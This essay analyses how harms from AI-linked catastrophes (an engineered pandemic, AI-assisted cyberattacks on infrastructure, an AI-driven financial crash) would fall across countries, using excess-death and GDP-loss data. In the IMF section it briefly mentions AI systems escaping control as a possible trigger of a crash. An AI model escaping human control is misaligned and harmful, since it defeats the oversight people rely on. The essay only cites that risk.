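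With that caveat, middle-income countries seem to have suffered most. Bolivia had the highest excess death rate in the Collaborators' estimates, at 6.1 times the global average, followed by Bulgaria at 5.4 times. Russia's rate was 3.1 times the average. Countries like these had many old or chronically ill people and weaker hospitals than the richest countries. Msemburi and colleagues found that lower-middle-income countries, which include India, had over half of all excess deaths. Sub-Saharan Africa's rate was below average, at 0.84 times the global figure, although four countries in the south of the region had some of the highest rates in the world.

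Whether rich countries did better than average depends on the estimate. The Collaborators' figures for the high-income region imply an r of 1.05. A later study, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, lowers it to about 0.9. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pooled 20 studies covering 79 countries, found about 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries and 133 to 150 in middle-income ones. The American death toll accounts for much of the disagreement. Without the United States, the high-income countries in the Collaborators' data had an average r of about 0.85.

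### Why the United States did so badly

Age partly explains why the United States had more excess deaths per person than the world as a whole. Covid-19 mostly killed old people, and about 17% of Americans are over 65, compared with 3% of people in low-income countries. One way to allow for age is to compare excess deaths with the deaths expected in normal times, since older populations have more of both. Msemburi and colleagues' estimates imply that Covid-19 raised deaths by about 13% worldwide and about 16% in the United States, where about 2.9 million people a year died before the pandemic. The American increase was only about 1.2 times the worldwide one, so age explains perhaps half of the gap in excess deaths per person.

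Age can't explain the rest. Japan has the oldest population of any large country, and its r was 0.37. Canada is similar to the United States in age and income, and its r was 0.5. Americans have high rates of obesity and diabetes, which make Covid-19 more dangerous, and millions had no health insurance. Policy and behaviour also mattered. Mississippi's death rate was more than three and a half times Washington State's, even though the two had the same federal government and access to the same vaccines. Mississippi is also poorer and less healthy, so the comparison doesn't isolate policy.

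In 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries in readiness for epidemics, but this preparedness did not protect it from COVID-19. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and found that scores like this did not usefully predict infection or fatality rates. Trust was a better predictor, with fewer infections in countries whose people trusted the government and each other.

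In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier comparisons had penalised well-prepared countries for having older populations and for counting their deaths properly. After adjusting for both, they found that higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths. Some of them had worked on the index, but the adjustment is sensible. The table shows the effect of counting alone, with an American r of 3.3 for reported deaths and 1.5 for excess deaths.

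Preparedness probably helps on average, but the United States is a conspicuous exception, which makes its r in the next pandemic hard to predict. The country had the money, laboratories and hospitals that should produce a low r, and a future government might use them better. But officials who look only at those assets will expect Americans to be better protected than they were last time.

### Severe pandemics count for more

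If a repeat of 1918 and a repeat of Covid-19 are equally likely, the expected r for the United States is about 0.4. This weights the r of each scenario (0.1 for 1918 and 1.5 for Covid-19) by its deaths. A simple average would give 0.8, but it ignores that the 1918 scenario kills about four times as many people. With the Department of Health's higher figure for American deaths, the weighted figure also rises to about 0.8. The United States is therefore still sheltered when Covid-19 is taken into account, but it may be only slightly sheltered.

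Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) did a fuller version of this exercise in *Pandemic risk: how large are the expected losses?* They estimated how often flu pandemics of each severity would occur and calculated an average of 720,000 deaths a year, although most years would have none and a few would have many millions. They put the combined cost of these deaths and lost income at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of the world's income. Most of this cost came from rare, severe pandemics.

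The expected loss was a smaller share of income in high-income countries (a little over 0.3%) than in lower-middle-income countries (1.6%). But high-income countries earned nearly two thirds of the world's income, so their expected loss was about a third of the global total in dollars. They had only a sixth of the world's people, so their dollar loss per person was about twice the average. A government that uses cost-benefit analysis in dollars would conclude that it has a lot to lose from pandemics, even if most of the deaths are in other countries.

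Fan and colleagues studied only natural influenza, so their estimates do not include any extra risk from engineered pathogens. They also wrote before Covid-19 showed that a rich country could have more than its share of the deaths.

### Late vaccines and unequal supply

Msemburi and colleagues' estimates imply that the American r fell from about 2.4 in 2020 to 1.1 in 2021. It fell because deaths in the rest of the world more than doubled, while American deaths stayed at about 466,000 a year. India's r rose from about 1 to 2.1, mostly because of a catastrophic wave in the middle of 2021.

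Rich countries vaccinated most of their adults that same year. Msemburi and colleagues say that infections spread faster than vaccines arrived in many large countries that had previously escaped the worst. They also mention more dangerous variants, the early lifting of restrictions and vaccine hesitancy, so vaccine supply was only one cause.

In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated the effect of vaccines by fitting a model of transmission to each country's deaths and then running it again without vaccines. Vaccination prevented an estimated 19.8 million deaths in its first year, or 63% of those that would otherwise have occurred. In the countries eligible for subsidised doses from COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, it prevented only 41%. If every country had reached WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its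 people by the end of 2021, about 600,000 more people would have lived.

*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) examines a more radical change, sharing doses according to need instead of wealth. In the model, this would have saved about 1.3 million lives by the end of 2021, but rich countries would have had to keep some restrictions for longer.

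These are large numbers, but even 1.3 million is under a tenth of the excess deaths in those two years. Nearly a third of the deaths came in 2020, before almost anybody had a vaccine, and India's worst wave came when vaccines were still scarce everywhere. Unequal vaccine supply widened the differences in deaths between countries, but it wasn't their main cause. It could matter far more in a disease that is also likely to kill young people, because a country without vaccines couldn't then rely on its young population to keep deaths down.

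### The Pandemic Agreement is still unfinished

Governments have agreed in principle to share better in the next pandemic. The World Health Assembly, which brings together WHO's member states, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. But the agreement lacks its key part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines, tests and medicines in return. The main text sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

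The Pandemic Agreement can't take effect without its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Negotiators have held nine rounds of talks since July 2025 without completing it. After the ninth round, in November 2026, Brazil's co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Negotiators plan more rounds from January to March. The deadline is the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

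The main dispute is over how firmly to link access to pathogens with the sharing of benefits. Cullinan's *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026) reports that most developing countries want drug companies to sign standard, binding contracts before receiving pathogen data. The European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised the approach as "transactional". African countries want samples and data to stay under national or regional control at all times, and want companies to get access only after signing. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that governments were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover.

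The United States left the negotiations in January 2025, when it also announced that it would leave WHO. So even a completed annex would not bind the country with the most frontier AI developers, although American drug companies could choose to take part.

An engineered pandemic might also weaken the bargain. A country where a new disease emerges can offer manufacturers something they want, such as the pathogen's genetic sequence. If the pathogen first appeared in Europe, or if its sequence were already public, poorer countries would have less to offer in exchange for vaccines. Some negotiators already argue that companies can get sequence data anyway. Pakistan replied on behalf of its region that finding data somewhere is different from getting it quickly, lawfully and in a way others can trace.

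### What a deliberate release could change

Evidence on AI is more relevant to how likely such a pandemic is than to who would die in it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than showing that the models do provide such help, and the practical obstacles to making a weapon remain.

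If AI makes biological attacks easier, the next pandemic could start almost anywhere. Natural pandemics tend to begin where people come into contact with infected animals, but an attacker might choose a large city in a rich country because it is a political target. The first places hit have no tests or treatments and little warning, which suggests that the United States would lose more lives if the attack began there. But the starting point alone doesn't determine a country's death toll. Covid-19 was first detected in China, which then had one of the lowest death rates in the world for two years.

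The ages of the people a disease kills could matter as much. If it killed only people over 65, at the same rate everywhere, age alone would give the United States an r of about 1.8, China 1.4, India 0.7 and low-income countries about 0.3. If it killed only people under 45, the American r would be about 0.85. The flu of 1918 was closer to the second case, and people under 45 would make up 86% of the deaths in Murray and colleagues' projection, according to NEJM Clinician. This is one reason estimates based on 1918 and Covid-19 differ so much for the United States. Age can't explain the whole difference, because 0.85 is still far above 0.1. Most of the rest comes from the assumed effect of income.

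The speed of the pandemic would also affect how unequally the deaths fell. Vaccines against Covid-19 took about a year, and most of the deaths in 2020 and 2021 came after the first ones were available. A pathogen that infected most of the world within three or four months would cause nearly all of its deaths before anyone had a vaccine, so rich countries would lose one of their main advantages. They would still have more oxygen and intensive care until their hospitals filled up. The most unequal outcome would probably come from a somewhat slower disease that gave rich countries time to vaccinate their own people but reached everybody else before factories could supply them. Unequal access to AI tools for designing vaccines could lengthen the delay between rich countries getting vaccines and other countries getting them.

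Closing the borders before an infection arrives works however fast the infection spreads. Australia and New Zealand, both island countries, had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021. The United States has two long land borders and some of the world's busiest airports, and the outbreak could start there.

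## Which countries would lose the most from AI-driven cyberattacks on infrastructure?

The United States would probably lose the most money, because it has the world's largest economy and that economy depends on computers. A smaller country would more likely suffer the largest loss as a share of national income, either because an attacker singled it out or because it relied on a few companies that the attack shut down. Deaths are much harder to predict, but most could be in poor countries even if rich countries lost most of the money.

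Distance protects a country less from cyberattacks than from a pandemic. New Zealand could close its borders to a virus, but its banks and hospitals run much of the same software as everybody else's. A country's losses depend on how much it relies on that software and how well it copes when the software fails, and the countries that rely on it most tend to cope better. Rich countries do more of their business through computers, so an hour of downtime costs them more. Poorer countries have weaker defences, less insurance and fewer engineers, so attacks are more likely to succeed there and repairs take longer.

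### A modelled attack on payments

The London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a cyberattack that disables a major payment system. They published the results for 107 countries alongside *Lloyd’s systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023). They count the cost to the organisations attacked, the disruption to businesses that can no longer pay or get paid, and the effects of lower productivity and consumer confidence. Lloyd's defines the loss as the shortfall in GDP over five years, compared with a forecast with no attack.

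The world would lose $2.2 trillion in the mildest version and $16 trillion in the worst. The headline figure of $3.5 trillion is an average weighted towards the more likely versions. The table shows average losses per person and as a share of GDP, using national population and GDP figures for 2023.

| | Five-year loss | Share of world loss | Relative exposure (r), in dollars per person | Loss as a share of one year's GDP |
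|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | $1.1 trillion | 31% | 7.6 | 4.0% |
| **China** | $470 billion | 13% | 0.8 | 2.6% |
| **Japan** | $200 billion | 6% | 3.7 | 4.8% |
| **Africa** | $42 billion | 1% | Below 0.1 | 1.5–2% |
| **World** | $3.5 trillion | 100% | 1 | 3.3% |

The range for Africa depends on whether the region includes North Africa.

The American r of 7.6 is mostly due to wealth. The average American loses about $3,200, roughly a hundred times the average African's loss of about $30. As a share of GDP, the American loss is only two to three times the African one. The United States loses 1.2 times the world average share, Japan 1.4 times and China 0.8 times.

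This ranking depends partly on the target of the attack. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's explains that service economies usually depend more on information technology than economies built on farming or heavy industry. Because the attack hits payments, the model bases each country's loss on its online shopping, financial services and financial markets, so a country with a lot of these will have a large loss. An attack on power stations or ports could produce a different order.

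The model may also underestimate how much poorer countries rely on electronic payments. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) puts digital transactions in Africa at more than $1.1 trillion in 2025, and many Africans keep their money in mobile-phone accounts instead of banks. If online shopping and stock markets are a poor guide to the use of these accounts, Africa's loss should be higher than the model estimates.

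The average version of this attack may not be a catastrophe. In a similar exercise, Lloyd's estimated that a pandemic would cause $13.6 trillion in losses, nearly four times as much. According to Insurance Business, the pandemic losses ranged from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, or 1.1% to 6.4% of world GDP. Those percentages imply that the world would otherwise produce about $650 trillion in five years, so the average cyberattack would reduce output by about 0.5% and the worst by about 2.5%. Lloyd's also expects a full recovery by the third year. Only the worst version is clearly on the scale of Covid-19 or the 2008 financial crisis.

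The probabilities deserve little trust. Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance of happening within five years but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event. These figures conflict, because a 1-in-30-year event has about a 16% chance of happening in five years. The estimates also predate the AI agents of 2026. Lloyd's thought that an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to cause this much damage, because payment companies mostly run their own separate software, but AI makes sophisticated attacks easier. Still, a higher probability would raise every country's expected loss in the same proportion, so each country's share of the total would stay the same.

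### How NotPetya spread from Ukraine

The best-documented real case is NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukraine's infrastructure. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) traces its spread. NotPetya got into Ukrainian firms through accounting software they used to file taxes. Multinational companies with branches in Ukraine used the same software, and the infection spread from those branches to their offices around the world.

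Eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia reported losses totaling $1.8 billion. The American drug company Merck lost $670 million, the delivery company FedEx $400 million and the Danish shipping company Maersk $300 million. Four of the eight are American, and those four account for 74% of the total.

A company's nationality shows only roughly where the harm falls. FedEx's losses, for example, came from TNT Express, its European business. Still, the pattern is similar to the one in Lloyd's model, where the biggest economy lost the most dollars but the largest proportional losses were elsewhere. Maersk's loss equaled about 0.09% of Denmark's GDP, while the four American companies' losses equaled about 0.007% of American GDP, so Denmark lost about 13 times as much relative to the size of its economy.

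Crosignani and colleagues then used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers of the eight companies, and compared them with similar firms whose suppliers had escaped the attack. The customers' annual profits fell by 1.3% of their assets, a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earns. A conservative estimate of their combined loss is $7.3 billion, four times the direct loss. Roughly two in five customers were American.

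Crosignani and colleagues found no significant losses among the companies that supplied the eight, or among the customers' own customers. Among the direct customers, the losses fell on those with few alternative suppliers. Customers with at least five suppliers in the relevant industry didn't lose profits, presumably because they could buy from somebody else.

That result is reassuring for a single attack on a handful of companies, but less so for an attack that uses AI to hit most of an industry at once, because the alternative suppliers would be down too. It is also more reassuring for rich countries than for poor ones, because the sample consists mainly of large listed firms. A small island that depends on one shipping line has no second supplier, and it wouldn't show up in the data.

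The affected customers also spent their cash reserves and borrowed more, which let them keep up investment and employment. American banks charged them higher interest but didn't cut the credit they had already promised. Firms in countries where banks lend less readily might have had to lay people off.

The $9.1 billion total leaves out Ukraine, the country that suffered most, because Crosignani and colleagues excluded Ukrainian firms, government agencies and hospitals. There is no good figure for Ukraine's loss, but its GDP in 2017 was about $112 billion, compared with about $19.5 trillion for the United States. Even if the United States had borne the entire $9.1 billion, a Ukrainian loss of more than about $52 million would have been larger as a share of GDP. The true loss was almost certainly higher than that, because NotPetya paralysed Ukrainian banks, businesses and government offices.

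NotPetya hurt Ukraine most because Russia chose it as the target, which no model of digital dependence would have predicted. The attack relied partly on code that the US National Security Agency had developed and that hackers had leaked two months earlier. It did severe damage in Ukraine and also cost American companies over a billion dollars. An AI model that is good at finding flaws in software could likewise leak and be used to harm both other countries and the one that developed it.

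A company's preparation also made a difference. A case study by Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA, 2022) uses Maersk to show the value of dividing a network into separate sections and a solid plan for recovering data. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Its staff handled most shipments by hand in the meantime, and volume fell by only 20%. The British advertising company WPP lost just $15 million, partly because it had never fully connected its systems.

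### Shared software

NotPetya spread through companies that had a branch in Ukraine. The worldwide computer failure of July 2024 instead hit customers of CrowdStrike, an American security company, which sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The failure was an accident, but it is a useful test of who is affected when one widely used product fails.

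Those 8.5 million machines were under 1% of all Windows computers, but the disruption was large because CrowdStrike's customers include many airlines, banks and hospitals. American companies use its products heavily and had some of the worst trouble, while China mostly escaped because few Chinese organisations buy from CrowdStrike. This difference between the two host countries had little to do with how rich or well prepared they are. A failure of Chinese software would probably disrupt China far more than the United States.

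The poorest countries were also less affected on the whole, since organisations that couldn't afford the expensive security software weren't exposed to the fault in it. Organisations that did use it recovered at very different speeds. Technicians had to restart many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most other US airlines recovered much sooner.

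Some software has no such boundaries. Linux, a free operating system, runs most of the world's web servers and is the basis of Android phones, in China as much as in the United States. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in a speech that the Linux project fixed more than a thousand security flaws in October 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI is speeding up the search for flaws like these. Anyone can download the fixes for free, but organisations with few technical staff take longer to install them. If attackers exploit a flaw in software that the whole world uses, the difference in harm between countries will depend mostly on how quickly each country can repair it. This favours rich countries, especially if they also get first access to the AI models that find the flaws.

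### What the figures for 2026 count

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the tools involved.

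The NCSC's statement doesn't include the number of attacks, so we can't tell from it whether Britain is doing better or worse than other countries. Three weeks earlier, Martin reported that experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Both statements can be true, because attackers may have started using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, and because AI agents are noisy, which makes their attacks easier to spot than a careful human's.

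The agents exploit weaknesses that defenders already know about, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. This helps countries more if their organisations can follow that practice. INTERPOL describes police cybercrime units in many African countries as short of staff, trained investigators and up-to-date tools.

Cheap attacks may also remove a protection that poor countries have had until now. When breaking into a network took a skilled team weeks of work, criminals had good reason to pick victims who could pay a large ransom. An AI agent can try the same known weaknesses on thousands of small organisations for very little money, and those that haven't installed updates are the easiest to get into. This would move some of the harm towards poorer countries. However, this is a guess about where attackers will go next, and the evidence from Africa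 is inconclusive.

According to INTERPOL, reported losses from cybercrime in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. INTERPOL attributes the rise in victims mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated deception.

But these annual figures look like the results of two police operations, because the match is too close to be a coincidence. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) reports that an operation across 19 African countries identified more than 35,000 victims and nearly $193 million in losses worldwide. CyberScoop's *Interpol-led crackdown disrupts cybercrime networks in Africa* reports that a second operation, in the summer of 2025, identified 87,858 victims and almost $485 million in losses.

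A single investment fraud in Zambia explains the whole increase. It accounts for 65,000 of the victims and an estimated $300 million in losses in INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025). Without it, the second operation would have found about 23,000 victims and $185 million in losses, both lower than the year before. The figures show what the police uncovered, but provide little evidence of whether Africa's losses grew. They also largely cover fraud rather than attacks on infrastructure such as power grids.

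INTERPOL also cites an estimate that cybercrime did at least $5 billion of direct damage in Africa in 2025, or about $3 per person. That is ten times the reported losses and probably closer to the truth, but INTERPOL warns that countries under-report and use different methods. Only 36 of the 49 countries it surveyed replied, with response rates of 94% in West Africa and 56% in East Africa.

Counts of attempted attacks are even less comparable. South Africa had 92% of the ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) that the security company TrendAI detected in Africa. South Africa has more computers worth attacking than its neighbours, but TrendAI also recorded nearly three times as many detections in Cabo Verde, which has about half a million people, as in Nigeria, which has more than 200 million. These counts are a poor guide to harm because a security company can only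 detect attacks where its software is running, and one badly infected network can produce thousands of detections.

Reported deaths from Covid-19 had a similar problem, but epidemiologists could get around it by estimating excess deaths. Cyberattack counts have no equally good correction, so countries with honest companies, strict reporting rules and competent police will look worse than they are. INTERPOL attributes the low number of ransomware cases in Central Africa to under-reporting.

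Cyberattacks have hit infrastructure in Africa. Uganda's electricity transmission company had a suspected ransomware incident in August 2025, and the South African Weather Service was among the victims in Southern Africa. In INTERPOL's survey, attacks on critical infrastructure made up 6% of reported cases, compared with 17% for online scams. These shares don't measure damage, because an attack on a power company and a stolen password each count as one case.

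### Who would die

Lloyd's measured lost GDP, and Crosignani and colleagues measured lost profits, so none of these figures counts deaths. But the effects on two companies in the Crosignani study show how an attack could kill people without anyone intending it. NotPetya left Merck unable to supply some vaccines to the American public health agency, and it cut off the other company's transcription service, which hospitals used.

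In the first few days, rich countries might be harmed more. Their hospitals keep records and run equipment on computers, and more of their patients depend on electrical devices at home. A clinic that still uses paper can carry on as before. After a few weeks the clinic's advantage would fade, because its medicines come through ports and suppliers that need computers. Rich countries would also have repaired more of their systems by then. A power failure long enough to threaten the food supply would be a much larger disaster.

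Lost income can kill people too. In Lloyd's payments scenario, Americans lose 4% of a year's income and Africans lose 1.5% to 2%. If losing 1% of income caused the same number of deaths per million people everywhere, the American death rate from lost income would be two to three times the African rate. Africans would have the higher death rate only if losing 1% of income killed more than two to three times as many people per million there.

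Losing the same share of income would very likely do more harm in a poor country than in a rich one. The average American income is about 40 times the average African one, and most Americans could cut their spending a lot before they went without food or medicine. In the 1918 pandemic, places with half the income had roughly double the death rate. The comparison is loose because a pandemic harms people differently from a loss of income, but it's hard to see why poverty would matter less here.

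The American r in lives is therefore probably below 1 for a long, worldwide disruption, but it could easily be above 1 for a short disruption or an attack aimed at the United States. China is harder to place because its income is close to the world average, it depends heavily on mobile payments, and it makes much of its own software.

### The host countries' stake

The United States would bear a large share of the financial losses from an attack like the one in Lloyd's payments scenario, which would tie its financial interests quite closely to the world's. The world would lose 3.2 times as much money as the United States, whereas in an extinction it would lose 24 times as many lives. China's share of the losses would be slightly smaller in the payments scenario than in an extinction. The world would lose 7.4 times as much money as China in the first case and about 6 times as many lives in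 the second.

This comparison measures the cyberattack's harm in money and extinction's in lives, which makes the cyberattack's ratio look better than it should. If governments valued lives in proportion to income, the United States would bear about 26% of the harm from extinction, because it has about 26% of the world's GDP. The ratio for extinction would then be 3.8 instead of 24, only a little worse than the cyberattack's 3.2.

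We can add deaths and financial losses together by counting every life at $10 million, as in the earlier example of an AI project. Suppose the payments attack also kills a million people worldwide, and Americans die at a quarter of the average rate. The total harm is then $13.5 trillion and the American part is $1.2 trillion, a ratio of 11. The ratio reaches 24, which is the ratio of the world's population to America's, only at about 3 million deaths. Below that, the United States has a larger stake in preventing the attack than its share of the world's population, even though most of the dead are foreigners.

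That number depends on the attack hitting payments, where American losses are especially large. If criminals used an American AI model mainly against badly defended hospitals and power companies in poor countries, the American share of the financial losses could be close to zero, leaving the American government with almost no selfish reason to prevent the attacks. Some of the harm would still reach the United States. Fraudsters operating from Southern Africa already target American and European companies, according to data in INTERPOL's assessment.

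## Which countries would pay for a financial crisis caused by AI?

If AI companies collapsed in value, Americans would lose far more money than anybody else, because they own most of the shares. But a financial crisis also does other kinds of harm, some of which fall on other countries. After the American mortgage crisis of 2008, economic output fell much further in Latvia than in the United States, and the crisis probably killed infants in African countries whose banks had almost nothing to do with the mortgages.

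Lost wealth is a fall in the market value of what people own. Lost output is the goods and services that nobody produces because firms have closed or workers are idle. Hardship is the suffering, such as hunger or untreated illness, that people face when they lose income they can't do without. A country can suffer badly from one of these and hardly at all from another.

AI could cause a financial crisis if investors lost faith in AI companies, or if the AI systems that banks and traders rely on failed or were attacked.

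### If investors lose faith in AI

Investors are paying now for profits that AI companies may not earn for years, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has repeatedly warned about this. According to the IMF's *global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), American listed companies are worth 226% of the country's annual output, compared with 132% in 2001. The same percentage fall in share prices would therefore do more damage than it did when the dot-com bubble burst.

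Companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres. The IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), writes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that the largest data centre operators' share of new investment-grade bonds (debt of companies that seem unlikely to default) rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years.

Some of the money invested in AI returns to the investor as revenue. *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, one of its biggest customers, and to put another $105 billion towards a data centre for OpenAI. The IMF reviewed 14 deals of this kind and found that they involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

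Suppose one large AI developer earns much less than it promised. It can't pay for all the computing capacity it has ordered, so the data centre operator's revenue falls too. The operator had borrowed against that revenue, so its bonds lose value. It orders fewer chips, which lowers the chipmaker's profits just as the chipmaker's stake in the developer is losing value. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell them to repay their lenders, and share prices fall further. Households lose savings and spend less, which leads to job losses, including among people who never owned AI shares.

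A financial crisis caused by AI might stop well short of a banking crisis. In *The Third Wave*, Gopinath (2026), a former chief economist of the IMF, points out that American household debt has fallen from 97% of GDP before the 2008 crisis to 67%, and that banks are in much better shape. She expects something closer to the dot-com crash. She is less sure about hedge funds and other non-bank lenders, because they disclose less. The American government also has less room to help, since its debt has risen from about 40% of GDP to 108%.

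### If AI systems fail or come under attack

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) how AI could turn an ordinary shock into a crisis. When a shock hits, every bank or fund must choose whether to stay or run. Those that stay keep lending and may buy assets that have become cheap, while those that run sell assets, cut off credit and hoard cash. The shock passes if most institutions stay. But if most run, the first to do so lose least, so an institution that expects the others to run should run before them.

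Human bankers face the same choice, but they take time to gather information, argue and call each other. AI systems could decide almost instantly. If many of them come from the same few suppliers or were trained on the same data, they are also more likely to reach the same decision. Danielsson and Uthemann think a crisis that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours, which is too fast for a central bank that needs a meeting to approve an emergency loan.

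The same systems could also make markets calmer. If they classify a shock as minor, they will buy while frightened people sell, which supports prices. The systems could therefore make small crises rarer but large ones more severe.

The explanation of how AI could cause a financial crisis is mostly theoretical. The nearest precedent is 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9% during the day. Most of the fall and the rebound happened within about half an hour. This shows that sales by some programs can trigger sales by others, but also that prices can recover before the damage spreads. A run on credit would be harder to undo, because a firm that can't renew a loan may go bankrupt within days.

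An attack on banks would start differently but could end in the same kind of run. Georgieva worries about attacks on payments, trading or people's access to their deposits. Suppose attackers shut down one large bank for several days. Its customers can't pay their bills, and other banks stop lending to it because they can't tell how much it has lost. When it reopens, customers withdraw their money in case it shuts down again, and customers of similar banks do the same. Lloyd's modelled a payments attack with a full recovery by the third year, but a bank run could make the damage last longer.

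The first losses would probably fall on countries with large, automated financial markets, above all the United States. How far the losses spread would depend a lot on access to dollars, the currency in which much of the world borrows. In 2008 and again in 2020, the US Federal Reserve arranged to lend dollars to 14 other central banks so they could support their own banks, but none of the 14 was in Africa or South Asia.

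### The IMF's downside scenario

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts that the world economy will grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. In the worst of the IMF's three scenarios for AI, growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower than otherwise, according to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Wall Street Journal. The IMF doesn't say which scenario is most likely, and stresses that this one isn't a forecast.

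In the scenario, AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than investors expect. Share prices plunge, investment falls in the United States, Asian exports fall and the dollar weakens. Growth slows in both rich and poor countries. The IMF adds that confidence in AI could also be destroyed if AI systems escaped control or someone used AI in a devastating cyberattack.

A loss of 1.3 points would reduce world growth to about 2%, whereas growth in 2009 was close to zero. Even the IMF's bad scenario is therefore milder than the 2008 crisis. An AI crash would need to be considerably worse, or coincide with another disaster, to count as a survivable catastrophe. The IMF's October 2025 scenario reduced growth by only 0.4%, but it assumed a moderate fall in AI shares, so the larger number doesn't mean that the danger has tripled in a year.

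Asian countries that make AI hardware would be among the first to lose output. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to 凤凰网. A sell-off of AI shares on 13 October lowered South Korea's main share index by 5.5%, as Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports.

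South Korea and Taiwan are very exposed because of American investment in AI. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. If companies halved that spending, demand would fall by 1.8% of American GDP. But much of the equipment is imported, so much of the lost output would be abroad. South Korea and Taiwan together have only about a tenth of America's GDP, so each dollar of cancelled orders would be about ten times as large relative to their economies as to America's.

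China would lose as both a builder and a supplier. It and the United States took more than 75% of net imports of AI computing hardware in 2025, according to 央广网's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a report on the website of China's state radio. In the IMF's optimistic scenario, where AI investment pays off well, world GDP is 0.6% higher by 2029 and China's is 0.7% higher. The report attributes China's gain to its own investment and its central place in Asian supply chains. If a crash worked through the same channels in reverse, China's loss would be slightly above average as a share of GDP, though gains and losses may not be symmetrical.

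Many low-income countries sell little to AI companies, so they have few orders to lose, but they are already in difficulty. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), energy importers with little connection to the technology boom face higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes.

### Who would lose the wealth

According to Gopinath, foreigners hold about $41 trillion of American equities, equal to 44% of the rest of the world's GDP. Before the 2008 crisis, the share was about 20%. In October 2025 she estimated how much investors would lose if American shares fell as far as they did in the dot-com crash. The per-person figures below are her totals divided by population.

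| | **United States** | **Rest of the world** |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost wealth** | Over $20 trillion | Over $15 trillion |
| **As a share of GDP** | About 70% | About 20% |
| **Per person** | About $59,000 | About $1,900 |

Americans would therefore bear about 57% of the lost wealth, although they are 4.1% of the world's people. Their relative exposure, r, would be about 14 in dollars per person. Most of that reflects how rich the United States is, but Americans' share of the loss would still be more than twice their share of the world's income, which is about 26%.

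The AI companies are American, and people everywhere tend to invest mostly in their own country's companies, through pensions if not directly. The United States therefore receives much of the gain when AI shares rise and bears much of the loss when they fall.

The world would lose 1.75 times as much wealth as the United States would. That ratio is well below the one for extinction, in which the world's loss would be 24 times the US loss if lives count equally, or 3.8 times if they count in proportion to income.

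Lost wealth is a poor measure of harm. If AI shares are overpriced, a crash would correct their price as well as do damage, and people who sold before the crash would keep the money. Much of the loss would also fall on people who can afford it, because the richest tenth of American households own the great majority of the shares that Americans hold.

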